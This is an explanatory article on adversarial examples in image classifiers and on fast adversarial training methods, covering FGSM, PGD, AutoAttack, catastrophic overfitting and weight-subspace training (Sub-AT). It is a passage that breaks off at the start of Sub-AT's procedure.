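# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and subspace adversarial training

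## Adversarial examples and how they are found

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. A person would call both the original and the altered picture a panda, while the classifier labels only the original correctly. Researchers have known of this weakness in deep neural networks since 2013 but have not removed it. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, describe a decade in which researchers proposed many defences and broke nearly as many.

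Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. At every update, it trains the network on adversarial examples newly made for its current weights. It is slow because making the examples takes extra passes through the network, and faster versions can fail suddenly. Several groups have tried to fix this by restricting training to a small number of directions. Some restrict how the network's weights may move and others restrict how the images may change, but both use the word "subspace".

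### What the attacker may do

Most of the experiments use three sets of images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size but divides them into a hundred classes, which makes them much harder to classify. Each pixel in a CIFAR image has three colour values, so the classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1.

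Inside the classifier, a function with adjustable weights w turns the input x into one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The loss L(x, y; w) is a single number for how badly those scores fit the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy,

L = log(exp z₁ + … + exp z_K) − z_y,

where z₁ to z_K are the scores of the K classes. It is close to zero when the correct score z_y towers over the rest, and it grows as another class overtakes it. Ordinary training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to push the loss up. There are therefore two gradients in play, one with respect to the weights and one with respect to the pixels, and it pays to keep them apart from the start.

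The altered image is x + δ, where δ is the change, or perturbation. Two common measures of its size are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two norms can rank two changes differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with both norms equal to 1. The first perturbation is therefore much smaller than the second by ℓ∞ but larger by ℓ2.

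The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested dozens of published defences at the customary budgets. On CIFAR-10 these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ (up to eight brightness steps out of 255 for every colour value) or 0.5 in ℓ2. On MNIST the budget is 0.3 in ℓ∞.

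Neither norm measures what people see. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls the formal definition of adversarial examples an ill-posed problem because perceptibility is subjective, and treats the norm as a stand-in for it. Johnson and Rim go further and argue that the conventional budgets now allow changes that people can see. They are plainly right about MNIST, where the budget of 0.3 is almost a third of the way from black to white. At such budgets, we can assume only that a person would still read the digit correctly.

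Attackers also differ in what they know about the network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge, along with goals and capabilities. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the network's outputs, or build an attack on another network and hope that it also works on the target.

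A robustness figure means little without the attack and perturbation budget used to measure it. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a clean accuracy of 87.3% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step white-box attack at 8/255, and 64.2% on images that the same attack generated using an independently trained copy. Such figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

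### The discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found adversarial examples in deep networks while testing the assumption that a network that recognises an image will also recognise all images very close to it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took a correctly classified image and a wrong label, and looked for the perturbation of smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce the wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched over the weighting. The method worked on every network and every image they tried. For AlexNet, the leading photograph classifier of the time, they published a set of altered pictures of different scenes, hardly distinguishable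 from the originals, that the network all labelled "ostrich".

Two further findings made adversarial examples harder to dismiss as a quirk. First, images made to fool one network also fooled others, including some trained on a separate half of the data. The rate of this transfer ranged from 2% to 87% among six small MNIST models. Second, the direction of a change to an image evidently mattered far more than its size. Adversarial digits with a distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, left digits that a person could hardly read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

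*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that requires only a linear classifier. Its score is w·x + b, the sum of each input value times its weight, plus a constant. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the attacker raises the score most by choosing δ = ε·sign(w), which shifts each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

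For a CIFAR image, a linear classifier has 3,072 weights. If each has size 0.01, with some positive and some negative, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. With ε at 8/255, or about 0.0314, the worst perturbation moves the score by 0.0314 × 30.72, or about 0.96. If the entries of the perturbation keep the same size but have random signs, their contributions mostly cancel. The total averages zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of entries, giving 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The worst perturbation therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability. If it gave an image's true class a probability of 62%, the worst perturbation would lower that to 39%, while the random one would leave it at about 62%.

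The factor of 55 is √3,072. It would be 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, so the attacker's advantage grows with image size. No single pixel has to change visibly, because the effect is the sum of thousands of tiny changes that all shift the classifier's output in the same direction.

Goodfellow and his co-authors tested the linear case on a logistic regression model that classified 3s and 7s with 1.6% error. Perturbing the images with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave similarly because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. A perturbation computed on this assumption caused a deep MNIST network to misclassify 89.4% of test images.

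The recipe's success does not quite show that the explanation is right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, so the test traced a straight line from an image to its adversarial version and counted how often the network switched from one linear piece to another. If the linear explanation held strictly, both images would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the line crossed more pieces in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This refutes the strict version but weakens a looser one less, because the network's output can bend slightly many times along the line and still change steadily, which is all the arithmetic above requires.

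### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

For a network that is not linear, the attacker can replace w by the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL, which says how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. This gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced in the same paper:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y; w)).

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. It then moves every pixel value by the whole budget in a single step. It uses the sign of the gradient because the budget is in ℓ∞. For an ℓ2 budget, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes, the attacker instead divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, which keeps the relative sizes of its entries.

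FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image for the entire length of the step. Where the loss surface curves, that trust is misplaced. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps and looks at the gradient again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y; w))).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each value separately.

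Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. With these settings, a pixel value that was 120 in the original image can range from 112 to 128. If earlier steps have raised it to 127 and the gradient is positive, the next step raises it to 129 and clipping returns it to 128. A value that was 200 and is now 197, with a negative gradient, moves to 195, which is within its range. A value that was 3 and is now 1, also with a negative gradient, stops at 0 because no pixel value can be lower, although the budget alone would allow −5. The attacker updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps, starting from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

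Taking more steps makes the attack stronger. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. To test whether PGD misses stronger adversarial examples, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though they granted that isolated points of much higher loss could exist.

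Croce and Hein found that PGD can nevertheless fail badly, and they attributed this to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, which starts with a step of twice the budget, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far. The second is Auto-PGD on a different loss, which compares the correct class's score with that of a chosen wrong class and divides by the spread among the top scores, so that scaling up all the scores no longer makes the gradient vanish. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The third, FAB, also targets nine classes and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two labels. These three are white-box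 attacks and take 100 iterations per run. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the four attacks individually left accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they left 44.04%.

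Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It became widely used for that purpose. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that listed AutoAttack accuracies for more than 120 defences.

### Subspaces, projections and principal components

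A subspace is the set of all points one can reach from the origin by moving only in a limited set of directions. For example, if a point on a flat sheet of paper is marked as the origin, a straight line through that point is a subspace of the sheet, because anyone who starts at the origin and moves only along the line stays on it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a subspace can itself have many dimensions.

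An orthonormal basis lists those directions as vectors of length 1, each perpendicular to all the others. For the line on the sheet, a single direction u is enough, for example 0.6 across and 0.8 up, which has length 1. The arrow v from the origin to the point 2 across and 1 up does not lie on the line. Its projection is the point on the line nearest to its tip. Multiplying the matching entries of u and v and adding the results gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the projection lies 2 units along u, at 1.2 across and 1.6 up. Projecting removes the remainder, 0.8 across and 0.6 down, which is perpendicular to the line.

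For d directions, the projection of v is P(Pᵀv), where the columns of the matrix P are the directions. Pᵀv gives the d coordinates of v along them, and P converts those coordinates back into a vector of the original size. This differs from the projection in projected gradient descent (PGD), which maps points onto the permitted region around an image and leaves points already inside it unchanged. Projecting onto a subspace removes a vector's components orthogonal to the subspace, however small the vector is.

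Principal component analysis chooses the directions from data. Suppose some dots on a sheet form a long thin cloud whose average is at the origin. The first principal component is the direction in which the dots spread out most, along the length of the cloud. The second is perpendicular to it, across the width. If the cloud is thin, replacing each dot with its projection onto the first component changes little. In high dimensions, one keeps the first d components for the same reason, assuming that the discarded ones carry little important information.

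### Two different subspaces

Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Subspace Adversarial Training*, make that bet about weights. Their method, Sub-AT, begins with a stretch of ordinary adversarial training and saves the network's weights at intervals. Each saved copy is one dot in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights, which means millions. The principal components of those dots become the columns of P, 80 of them by default for CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. Training then starts again from the first saved copy and updates the weights by

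w ← w − η·P(Pᵀg),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the current batch of adversarial images and η is the learning rate. Nothing in this procedure restricts the perturbations. The attack that makes the images ranges over the whole budget, in all 3,072 directions.

Other methods restrict the perturbations instead of the weights. They choose a few directions in the space of images, or in the space of features (the activations inside the network), and train only against perturbations that combine those directions. A recent method by Johnson and Rim uses the network's pattern of activations for each image to find a handful of directions, fewer than the network has layers. Training then penalises the network for responding strongly to changes along them.

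Written as optimisation problems, the two restrictions fall in different places. Both kinds of method look for weights that keep the loss low under the worst permitted perturbation:

- Sub-AT: minimise over w in w₀ + span(P) the average of max L(x + δ, y; w), where δ is any perturbation within the budget.
- Confined perturbations: minimise over all w the average of max L(x + δ, y; w), where δ is within the budget and also in span(U).

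Here w₀ is the starting point, and span(P) is the set of all linear combinations of the columns of P. The span of U is defined the same way, but its columns are directions in image space. P defines a weight subspace, which restricts the weights, and U defines a perturbation subspace, which restricts the perturbation.

Subspace Adversarial Training (Sub-AT) operates in parameter space, but its name misleads many readers because it suggests training against an adversary who must stay inside a subspace. Mądry and colleagues were already discussing a "subspace view of adversarial examples" in 2017, by which they meant directions in image space. Johnson and Rim explicitly distinguish their work from Sub-AT because theirs operates in input space.

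Confusing Sub-AT with training against perturbations confined to a subspace leads to wrong expectations about how each might fail. Sub-AT trains a network on perturbations in every direction, but the network's weights can move in only 80 directions, which may not be enough to reach a good solution. A network trained against confined perturbations can reach any weights, but it is trained on only some of the changes an attacker could make, and a real attacker can use perturbations outside the subspace. The dimensions of the two subspaces are not comparable either. Johnson and Rim cite an early estimate that adversarial perturbations of MNIST digits occupy some tens of directions, which looks close to Sub-AT's 80, but those are directions among 784 pixels, while Sub-AT's are among millions of weights.

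## Adversarial training and the two ways it overfits

Sub-AT and the methods that confine perturbations both modify standard adversarial training, which restricts neither the directions of the weights nor those of the perturbations. Mądry and colleagues stated its aim as a min-max problem, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write as

min over w of E [ max over δ in B(x, ε) of L(x + δ, y; w) ].

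E is the average over the training images x and their labels y. B(x, ε) is the set of perturbations with norm at most ε that keep all pixel values between 0 and 1. The inner problem is to find, with the weights fixed, the permitted perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations.

### One update and its cost

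For each update, the training program draws a batch of images, typically 128, and attacks them with K steps of PGD, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. It then runs the adversarial images through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step against that gradient.

Mądry and colleagues justified the weight step with Danskin's theorem. If an image has a single worst perturbation, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, however, so training minimises a loss that may be lower than the true worst-case loss. This loss can fall because the network has become more robust, or because the attack has become worse at finding perturbations with high loss. The second possibility causes most of the trouble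 with attacks that use little compute.

Each update with a K-step attack takes K + 1 forward and K + 1 backward passes, while ordinary training takes one of each. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) counts eleven of each for ten-step PGD and two for FGSM. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 391 batches of 128, so 100 epochs (passes through the training set) take about 39,000 forward-backward pairs with ordinary training, 78,000 with FGSM and 430,000 with ten-step PGD. Measured times differ less. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in these experiments, on one graphics card took 0.57 hours with ordinary training and 2.34 hours with ten-step PGD.

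In *Adversarial training for free* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues presented one way to reduce the computation adversarial training requires. A single backward pass can compute both the pixel gradient and the weight gradient, but PGD training uses only one of them each time. Their method uses both, updating the perturbation and the weights together. It replays each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and trains for fewer epochs to compensate.

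Wong, Rice and Kolter made a simpler proposal in 2020, in *Fast is better than free*. They set K to 1 and started FGSM from a random point δ₀ within the budget:

δ = clip(δ₀ + α·sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀, y; w))).

This method, FGSM-RS, can work well. Teymourian and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack accuracy was 42.5% with FGSM-RS, 42.2% with the free method and 46.2% with ten-step PGD. But when they used FGSM-RS on the larger WideResNet-28, AutoAttack accuracy was 0.00%.

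### Catastrophic overfitting

That zero is the result of catastrophic overfitting. To observe this, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. In three runs with different random seeds, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network remained robust to the FGSM attack used for training.

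Pan then saved the network at much shorter intervals. Most of the fall took only 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the directions of FGSM, the training attack, and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. FGSM had stopped pointing towards the perturbations that fool the network, and Pan concludes that the network was by then effectively training on clean images. Pan traces the collapse to a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss.

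Weak attacks with several steps can miss the collapse too. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. This is gradient masking, in which the network looks robust because the gradients an attack follows no longer lead it to adversarial examples. The only early sign was the cosine, which declined over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Checking once per epoch would usually miss this decline.

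The collapse reaches some images earlier than others. About 16% of the images that were robust at first became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The images that became vulnerable early tended to be those that the network had classified by the narrowest margin before the collapse. A second, independent run showed a similar order.

### Robust overfitting and the best checkpoint

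Multi-step training usually avoids this collapse but has a slower problem called robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. Robust accuracy keeps improving on the training images, but on unseen images it peaks and then declines over many epochs. The attack used in training still works, but what the network learns from the attacked images generalizes less and less to new ones.

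*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) looks for a common cause of both kinds of overfitting and links them to the loss of features that several classes share, as cars and trucks share wheels. A measure of this sharing fell very low after catastrophic overfitting. This shows that the loss of shared features accompanies catastrophic overfitting, but the features could equally have disappeared because the network was no longer being trained on effective attacks.

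The usual remedy for robust overfitting is to keep the best checkpoint. For example, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) sets aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measures PGD-10 accuracy on them during training, and keeps the weights that score highest. The images have to come from outside the test set, or the choice of checkpoint would inflate the final score. Averaging the weights over the course of training also helps. In the benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5%, with the best checkpoint used in both cases.

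Keeping the best checkpoint can also hide catastrophic overfitting in published results, because the saved weights may come from before the collapse. Pan and Yao report 37.3% AutoAttack accuracy for plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, whereas Teymourian and colleagues report 0.00%. The best checkpoint may still perform poorly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FGSM-RS at 16/255 in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. The final network had 80.8% clean accuracy and no robustness. The best checkpoint had 12.6% AutoAttack accuracy but only 54.7% clean accuracy, because it came from early in training.

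### Explanations that look at the attack

FGSM's single long step can overshoot when the loss surface curves. Suppose that moving an image t brightness steps in the FGSM direction changes its loss by t − t²/6, in arbitrary units. The loss peaks at t = 3, where it is 1.5 above its starting value. FGSM jumps straight to t = 8, where the loss is 2.67 below its starting value. PGD with steps of 2 would alternate between t = 2 and t = 4, where the loss is 1.33 above its starting value. Training on the FGSM image does nothing to lower the loss at the peak.

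Andriushchenko and Flammarion identified this local non-linearity as the cause of the collapse in 2020. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y; w), ∇ₓL(x + η, y; w)),

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is zero when the pixel gradients at the two points have the same direction, as they would on a flat slope. The timing fits the explanation. In an FGSM run by Teymourian and colleagues, this alignment began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The shape of the loss after a collapse fits too. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths and found that its accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist steps of about the length used in training, and a shorter step could fool it.

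GradAlign is slow because training has to differentiate through a gradient. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 1,902 for FGSM-RS. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, it took longer than PGD training. It also collapsed in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The penalty's strength has to suit the budget, so those failures may reflect tuning rather than a flaw in the explanation.

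*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) focuses on the images that the overshooting produces. The FGSM image at t = 8 is an abnormal adversarial example, meaning that the attack lowered its loss instead of raising it. When Lin trained using FGSM with a random start at 16/255, training collapsed in the ninth epoch, and the onset of the collapse was closely tied to the appearance of these examples. Training on them further distorts the boundary between classes, which produces more of them. Lin suppresses them with a regulariser called AAER.

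AAER needs no more passes than FGSM, but other researchers have had mixed results with it. Teymourian and colleagues measured 44.0% AutoAttack accuracy with AAER on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. They got the same figure with N-FGSM, a simpler method that uses larger random noise and does not clip the result to the budget. With ResNet-18, AAER's clean accuracy averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 33 points, so at least one run must have failed to learn even the clean images. On PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue, its AutoAttack accuracy was 1.9%, so suppressing abnormal examples evidently does not always keep the network robust.

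### Explanations that look at the data

Some collapsed networks classify attacked images better than clean ones, which curvature alone does not explain. In the most extreme case that Teymourian and colleagues report, a PreActResNet-18 trained with FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet correctly classified 36.6% of clean images and 88.2% of FGSM images. The perturbation itself must therefore help to identify the class. It can do so because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so information about the label can leak into the perturbation.

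In *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed that the data can cause the collapse. They added a faint pattern tied to the class to each training image, and single-step training then collapsed at budgets that were safe with the original images. The patterns were useful for classification but could not make the network robust by themselves. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the data and the collapse followed. The experiment does not show that natural images contain equivalent patterns, or that such patterns cause every collapse.

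Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some training images, so that the network later assigns any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding patterns to all the images without changing their labels, so that the network learns the patterns instead of the pictures. Under the backdoor explanation, FGSM perturbations become weak triggers of this second kind, and the network develops a separate pathway for recognizing them.

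To test this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushed individual perturbations away from their class average. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, this raised the final PGD-10 accuracy of FGSM-RS from 0% to 34.0%, which supports the idea that perturbations share a class-specific component and that the component matters. Another result is harder to explain. The perturbations for different classes formed distinct groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards, whereas a trigger that identifies the class should make them easier to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation, which is possible but makes the comparison with backdoors less exact.

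The account suggests two remedies. One is to fine-tune a collapsed network on clean images for an epoch, as one might to remove a backdoor, and then resume adversarial training. Some versions of this rescued all three runs, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. The other follows from their finding that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights. For each weight w in a convolutional layer whose average absolute weight is m, they add a penalty of about

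exp(|w − m|/m − 10)·|w − m|.

The penalty multiplies the deviation of a weight of 3m by e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, which leaves that weight almost unconstrained. It multiplies the deviation of a weight of 15m by e⁴, or about 55. The penalty therefore depends on the size of each individual weight, unlike Sub-AT, which limits the directions in which the weights can move together.

With this penalty, FGSM-RS at 16/255 stayed stable in all three runs. Ordinary weight decay did not prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights prevented it only some of the time. The runs with the penalty ended with 15.7% AutoAttack accuracy, below the 18.1% of NuAT, an older method that penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. Zhao and colleagues reached 22.2% by combining the penalty with a method that starts each attack from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs.

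### SORA and the quadratic upper bound

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, keeps the single step but adjusts its length to the curvature. It compares the pixel gradient g before the step with the gradient g′ after it. The second gradient is almost free, because the backward pass for the weight update only has to continue to the pixels. With p = sign(g), the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁ gives the slope at the end of the step relative to the slope at the start, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. SORA keeps a running average v of this ratio and sets the maximum step for the next batch to

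α* = min(2ε, α₀/(1 − v)).

In the example above, the slope is 1 at the start and 1 − 8/3 = −1.67 after a step of 8. If α₀ were the step just taken, the formula would give 8/2.67 = 3, which is exactly the distance to the peak. SORA instead uses a constant α₀ of 0.02, or about 5/255, so it shortens the step when it should, but not to the exact distance of the peak. It then draws a separate step length between 0 and α* for each colour value. It clips only to valid pixel values, so training perturbations can exceed the budget used for testing.

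Adjusting the step hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training. Its AutoAttack accuracy with PreActResNet-18 was 43.8%, against 44.0% for N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, SORA kept changing the step and reached 35.5%, against 1.9% for N-FGSM. Removing the adaptive step there reduced PGD-10 accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random variation in step length lowered it by only 0.2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet-28, SORA's robust accuracy was 14.3%, against 16.6% for N-FGSM, though its clean accuracy was six points higher. This result is an exception to Teymourian and colleagues' claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting.

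You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss. Let z be the network's scores for the clean image and z′ its scores for the attacked one. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature with respect to them never exceeds 1/2. It follows that

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)·∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖².

Training minimises the right-hand side instead of L(z′). Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and z = (2, 0), so the clean loss is 0.13. If the attack changes the scores to (0, 1), the true loss is 1.31 and the bound is 1.73. If the attack instead changes them to (5, 0), the true loss drops to 0.01 but the bound is 2.02. Ordinary training would reward the network for this abnormal example, but the bound penalises it because any large change in the scores increases the bound.

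With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bound raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 48.3% to 49.9% for ten-step PGD, while lowering clean accuracy by 0.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. It barely improved some of the stronger single-step methods and made FGSM-RS worse, reducing AutoAttack accuracy from 43.3% to 38.5% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee attribute this to the poor quality of FGSM-RS's adversarial examples. The bound limits the change in scores only at the point the attack reaches, so it cannot compensate for an attack that finds poor adversarial examples.

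Pan and Yao's benchmark gives a fairer comparison of older methods, though it includes neither SORA nor the quadratic bound. It trains 21 methods under the same conditions, with three runs each. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18 at the best checkpoint. LIET removes label information from the training perturbations.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
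|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods come within half a point of PGD with averaged weights and take about 40% as long to train. A good result on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee one on other datasets. NuAT's AutoAttack accuracy fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.9% and 19.8%. LIET did much better than NuAT, with 26.6% and 19.9%.

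## Adversarial training inside a subspace of the weights

Most of the fast methods compared so far change the attack or the loss and let the weights move in any direction that lowers the loss. Sub-AT instead restricts those directions, without changing the attack or the loss. The idea comes from work on ordinary training, which found that a network with many thousands of weights can learn while its weights move in only a few directions.

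### Training a network in few directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, fixed a network's random initial weights w₀ and drew a random matrix P with d columns. They then trained only the d numbers v in

w = w₀ + Pv.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" defines a problem's intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which training in a random d-dimensional subspace of the weights works well enough. In one example, 1,000 adjustable numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, and training in random subspaces did first succeed at d = 10. For an MNIST network with 199,210 weights, about 750 dimensions were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. This number changed little with network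 size. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

The figure of 750 directions depends on the 90% threshold. The number needed to match ordinary training completely varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that such a measurement also depends on the optimiser.

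A small set of random directions also retains little of the gradient. Projecting a gradient onto d random directions in a space of n weights retains, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length. PreActResNet-18, the network in most of the Sub-AT experiments, has about 11 million weights, so 80 random directions would retain about 0.3% of the gradient's length.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, instead took the directions from ordinary training. They called the method Dynamic Linear Dimensionality Reduction (DLDR). They trained ResNet8, a small network with 78,330 weights, on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and saved the weights after each one. Five principal components accounted for over 90% of the variance among the saved weights. They then returned to the initial weights and trained again in 15 directions. This second run reached 85.18% test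 accuracy, compared with 83.84% for ordinary training. Earlier researchers had reached only 58.35% with 7,982 random directions, and 70.26% when they drew new directions at every step.

A computer can regenerate random directions from a seed, so 750 numbers and two seeds fully describe the MNIST network above. DLDR needs more than 15 numbers, because each of its 15 directions is a list of 78,330 entries. Finding these directions also took an ordinary training run. The experiment shows that this run stayed close to a 15-dimensional subspace, and that a second run could do at least as well without leaving it.

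Li, Tan and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. If a network's layers are infinitely wide and training changes its weights only slightly, the network behaves like a linear function of its weights. Every update then combines the same fixed vectors, the gradients of the network's outputs for the training images at the initial weights. If a few directions capture most of these vectors, they also capture most of the path of training. Li, Tan and colleagues called both conditions too idealised and relied on experiments for real networks. The argument also doesn't fully cover adversarial training, because it assumes fixed training images and the attack changes them at every update.

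Restricting the weights to a subspace can also limit what a network memorises. When Li, Tan and colleagues replaced 90% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, training in the subspace still gave over 50% test accuracy. In Sub-AT, a group that again included Tao Li and Xiaolin Huang used the same restriction to counter the two kinds of overfitting in adversarial training.

### From saved weights to directions

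Sub-AT starts with ordinary adversarial training from random initial weights w₀, saving the weights at regular intervals and stopping this training before robustness collapses. This gives t checkpoints, including w₀.

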